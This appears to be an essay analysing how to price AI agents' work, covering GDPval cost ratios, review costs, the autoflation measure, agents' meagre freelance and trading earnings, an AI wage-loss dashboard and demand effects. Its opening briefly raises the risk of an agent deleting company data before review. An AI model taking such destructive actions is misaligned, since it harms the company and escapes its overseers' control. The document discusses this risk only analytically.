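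Agents that act directly on a company's systems add a risk that reviewing the deliverable can't remove, because an agent may delete data before the review begins. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that deleting data takes very little computation but can do disproportionate harm.

The 1.18 ratio also comes from multiplying the average failure rate by the average human cost, although models lost more often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks cost $100 and half $622, and GPT-5 wins 50% of the cheaper ones and 28% of the expensive ones. The average cost and win rate are still $361 and 39%, but redoing the failed tasks costs an average of $249 per task attempted instead of $220, and the ratio falls to about 1.08.

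Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate that GPT-5's ratio rises to 1.63 if the expert keeps retrying until the model succeeds. This assumes the model has the same chance of success on every attempt. If it failed the same 61% of tasks every time, a second attempt would only add another review, and the saving would disappear. The actual ratio is probably somewhere in between, since an expert can improve the request after seeing what went wrong.

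Other omissions make the model look worse than it is. Human work usually needs review too. If checking each human deliverable costs $86, including the redone ones, GPT-5's ratio rises to 1.24. A failed deliverable may also be a useful draft. If fixing it takes half as long as starting again, the ratio is 1.83.

The required quality matters even more. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing deliverables "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". For a client who only needs usable work, the failure rate is therefore closer to 18% than 61%. This raises the ratio to about 2.4 and the savings from 15% to 58%.

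*Joules-to-GDP* subtracts the cost of running the AI but not the cost of reviewing its work. Subtracting GDPval's $86 for review would turn GLM 5.2's $72 of value per task into a loss of about $14. Review would also take more time than the model saved, since GDPval's graders needed about 1.8 hours to assess a deliverable and the model saved 1.64 hours of expert time per task. The comparison is rough because *Joules-to-GDP* weights occupations by sector GDP and employment, and GDPval's averages don't.

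### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when each project goes to the cheapest producer whose work is acceptable:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of lowest acceptable costs ÷ sum of human prices)

Suppose people charge $1,000, $200 and $100 for three projects. AI agents fail the first, complete the second for $5 and complete the third for $120. The lowest costs of acceptable work are then $1,000, $5 and $100, so the total falls from $1,300 to $1,105 and autoflation is 15%. The agents' success on the third project doesn't affect autoflation because a person charges less for it.

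At launch, autoflation on the Remote Labor Index was close to zero. The gross prices for all the agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested, including both GPT-5 setups, add up to $6,626. Even if no two agents had completed the same project, autoflation from these agents would have been at most 4.6%. Manus's successes alone made it at least about 1%.

The calculation gives a failed AI deliverable an infinite cost, so the project goes to the human at the usual price. In this calculation, the client pays nothing for the failed attempt or for finding out that it failed.

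These costs can be large. At the index's average price, Fable 5's roughly 38 successes would have a gross price of about $24,000, while trying it on all 240 projects could cost up to $36,000 at its limit of $150 each. The real bill was probably lower, but if Fable 5 cost more than about $100 per project on average, the client would lose money even before paying anyone to check the work. Autoflation counts only the cost of the successes, which would be at most $5,700.

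Failures are also hard to spot. A client who relied on the Center for AI Safety's overgenerous AI judge would have accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, at least 28 of which were unacceptable. Wrongly passing the $22,500 project alone would add almost 16 percentage points to autoflation.

A client who knew in advance which projects an agent could handle would avoid most of these costs. For example, a client might reasonably try an agent first for a retro game's sound effects but not for apartment designs. Autoflation is therefore best read as an upper limit on what clients could save on these projects with the agents tested, at the prices people used to charge. Clients would get closer to that limit if they could better predict which projects an agent will complete.

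It also measures the cost of producing the work, which may differ from what clients pay. If only one company had an agent that could make a $600 animation for $50, that company could charge $550 and keep most of the saving.

### What agents have earned in real markets

There is little evidence of how much agents actually earn from freelance work. The agents in Upwork's benchmark earned nothing, because people had already done the jobs. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that some clients' agents have acted as buyers on Upwork, posting jobs they can't complete on their own, so far without much success.

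Most accounts of agents looking for work are blog posts that present themselves as written by the agents. One of them, sami openlife's *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?*, gives figures for a marketplace designed for AI agents. It had 931 agents, 2,700 jobs and a total volume of $16,300, or about $6 per job and $17.50 per agent. When sami openlife tried to bid on a $5 article, the site returned an error because the agent's payout account wasn't set up.

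The other accounts are no more encouraging. *25 Bids, 0 Acceptances*, by Aurora, describes two days of bidding that won no work, and *I Listed My AI Agent on 5 Marketplaces*, by kai-agent-free, reports bids of $3 to $8 for small jobs. These are anecdotes, and someone with a profitable agent may prefer not to advertise it. Aurora used only platforms that don't verify a human identity, which rules out many of the places where clients spend a lot of money. The posts show that some agents struggled to get hired, not that they were unable to do the work.

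Agents have handled more money in financial markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting prices, and the later one lost money. Trading is very different from freelance work, but it too shows that an agent can operate in a real market without making a profit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) concludes that evidence that agents can support themselves economically is still limited. It relies partly on the 2.5% automation rate from 2025, which is now far too low, but its conclusion about income still seems right.

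If many capable agents did compete for jobs, they could earn much less than the old payouts. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market in which eight language models bid against each other. The most successful, GPT-OSS-120B, won its jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget, while the others averaged 73% to 87%. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, the agents undercut each other and prices kept falling. The percentages may not carry over to real clients, because the simulated clients chose by a fixed formula for price and reputation. However, agents have no living expenses to set a minimum price.

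For now, much of the money from AI work probably goes to people who use the tools. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in early 2026 than a year earlier, while average revenue per contract fell by 13%. This implies that total revenue from these contracts rose by about 65%.

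### The wage-loss dashboard

Claims about the whole economy often start from what workers lose instead of what clients save. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (July 2026) introduced a tool that combines job cuts attributed to AI with the average salary of the workers affected to estimate the loss per person in each US state. The center cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. It also gives the example of a software engineer whose lost job takes at least $90,000 a year out of the local economy.

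If all 100,000 workers had earned $90,000, the lost wages would come to $9 billion a year. This figure, like an imputed price, is an amount of labor multiplied by a wage. The announcement also mentions the 15.8% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, but the calculation it describes doesn't use that rate, so the dashboard can't show that success on the benchmark leads to job losses.

The center acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and jobs that AI creates. Re-employment alone would cut the $9 billion to $4.5 billion if the average worker found an equally well-paid job after six months. The salaries that companies save also go to others, perhaps shareholders, customers or AI companies, though often not in the same town.

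The count of job cuts could be too low or too high. The center says the count includes only companies that attribute layoffs to AI in regulatory filings, so it misses those that don't give a reason. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, so it doesn't rely on companies' explanations. Padilla (2026), in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*, reported that when the tracker launched in June, it showed no statewide rise in claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. This is evidence against large job losses in California at that point, but it doesn't rule out harm to freelancers, who usually can't claim, or to graduates who can't find work.

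Workers can also lose income without losing their jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations with different levels of AI use. It estimates that slower wage growth costs workers $28 billion a year, and it found no detectable job losses. A dashboard based on job cuts would not include this lost income.

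### When cheaper work changes demand

Multiplying old prices or salaries by the amount of work AI can do assumes that demand stays the same. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes the standard objection that lower costs can increase demand enough for employment in an industry to grow.

Suppose clients buy 1,000 product animations a year at $600 each, and AI cuts the price to $150. If they still buy 1,000, they save $450,000. If they buy 5,000, their spending rises from $600,000 to $750,000, but they gain more than $450,000 because they also get 4,000 extra animations. If the most they would have paid for each extra animation is spread evenly between $150 and $600, the extra animations are worth $900,000 more to them than they paid, which brings the total gain to $1.35 million. Pricing all 5,000 at the old $600 would give $3 million, which is far too high because clients wouldn't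 have bought most of them at that price. Animators would have more work only if each animation still needed more than a fifth of the human hours it used to take.

There are signs that demand for freelance work is both shrinking and growing. According to 虎嗅网, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI had noticeably reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so many of its payouts may come from sales that would not happen now.

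AI-related projects, by contrast, have larger budgets, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details. After adjustment for the type of work and the month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours. Clients seem to be buying larger projects at about the same hourly rate. These are associations, and clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

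Total earnings can also stay stable while large changes occur in who earns the money. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers on one platform, where total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT came out. Many new freelancers joined, while established ones submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids.

Some of the value never appears in prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that US consumers gain $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. For example, a small business owner who gets a usable logo from a free chatbot benefits from it, even though the sale price is zero and a designer may have lost a $200 job.
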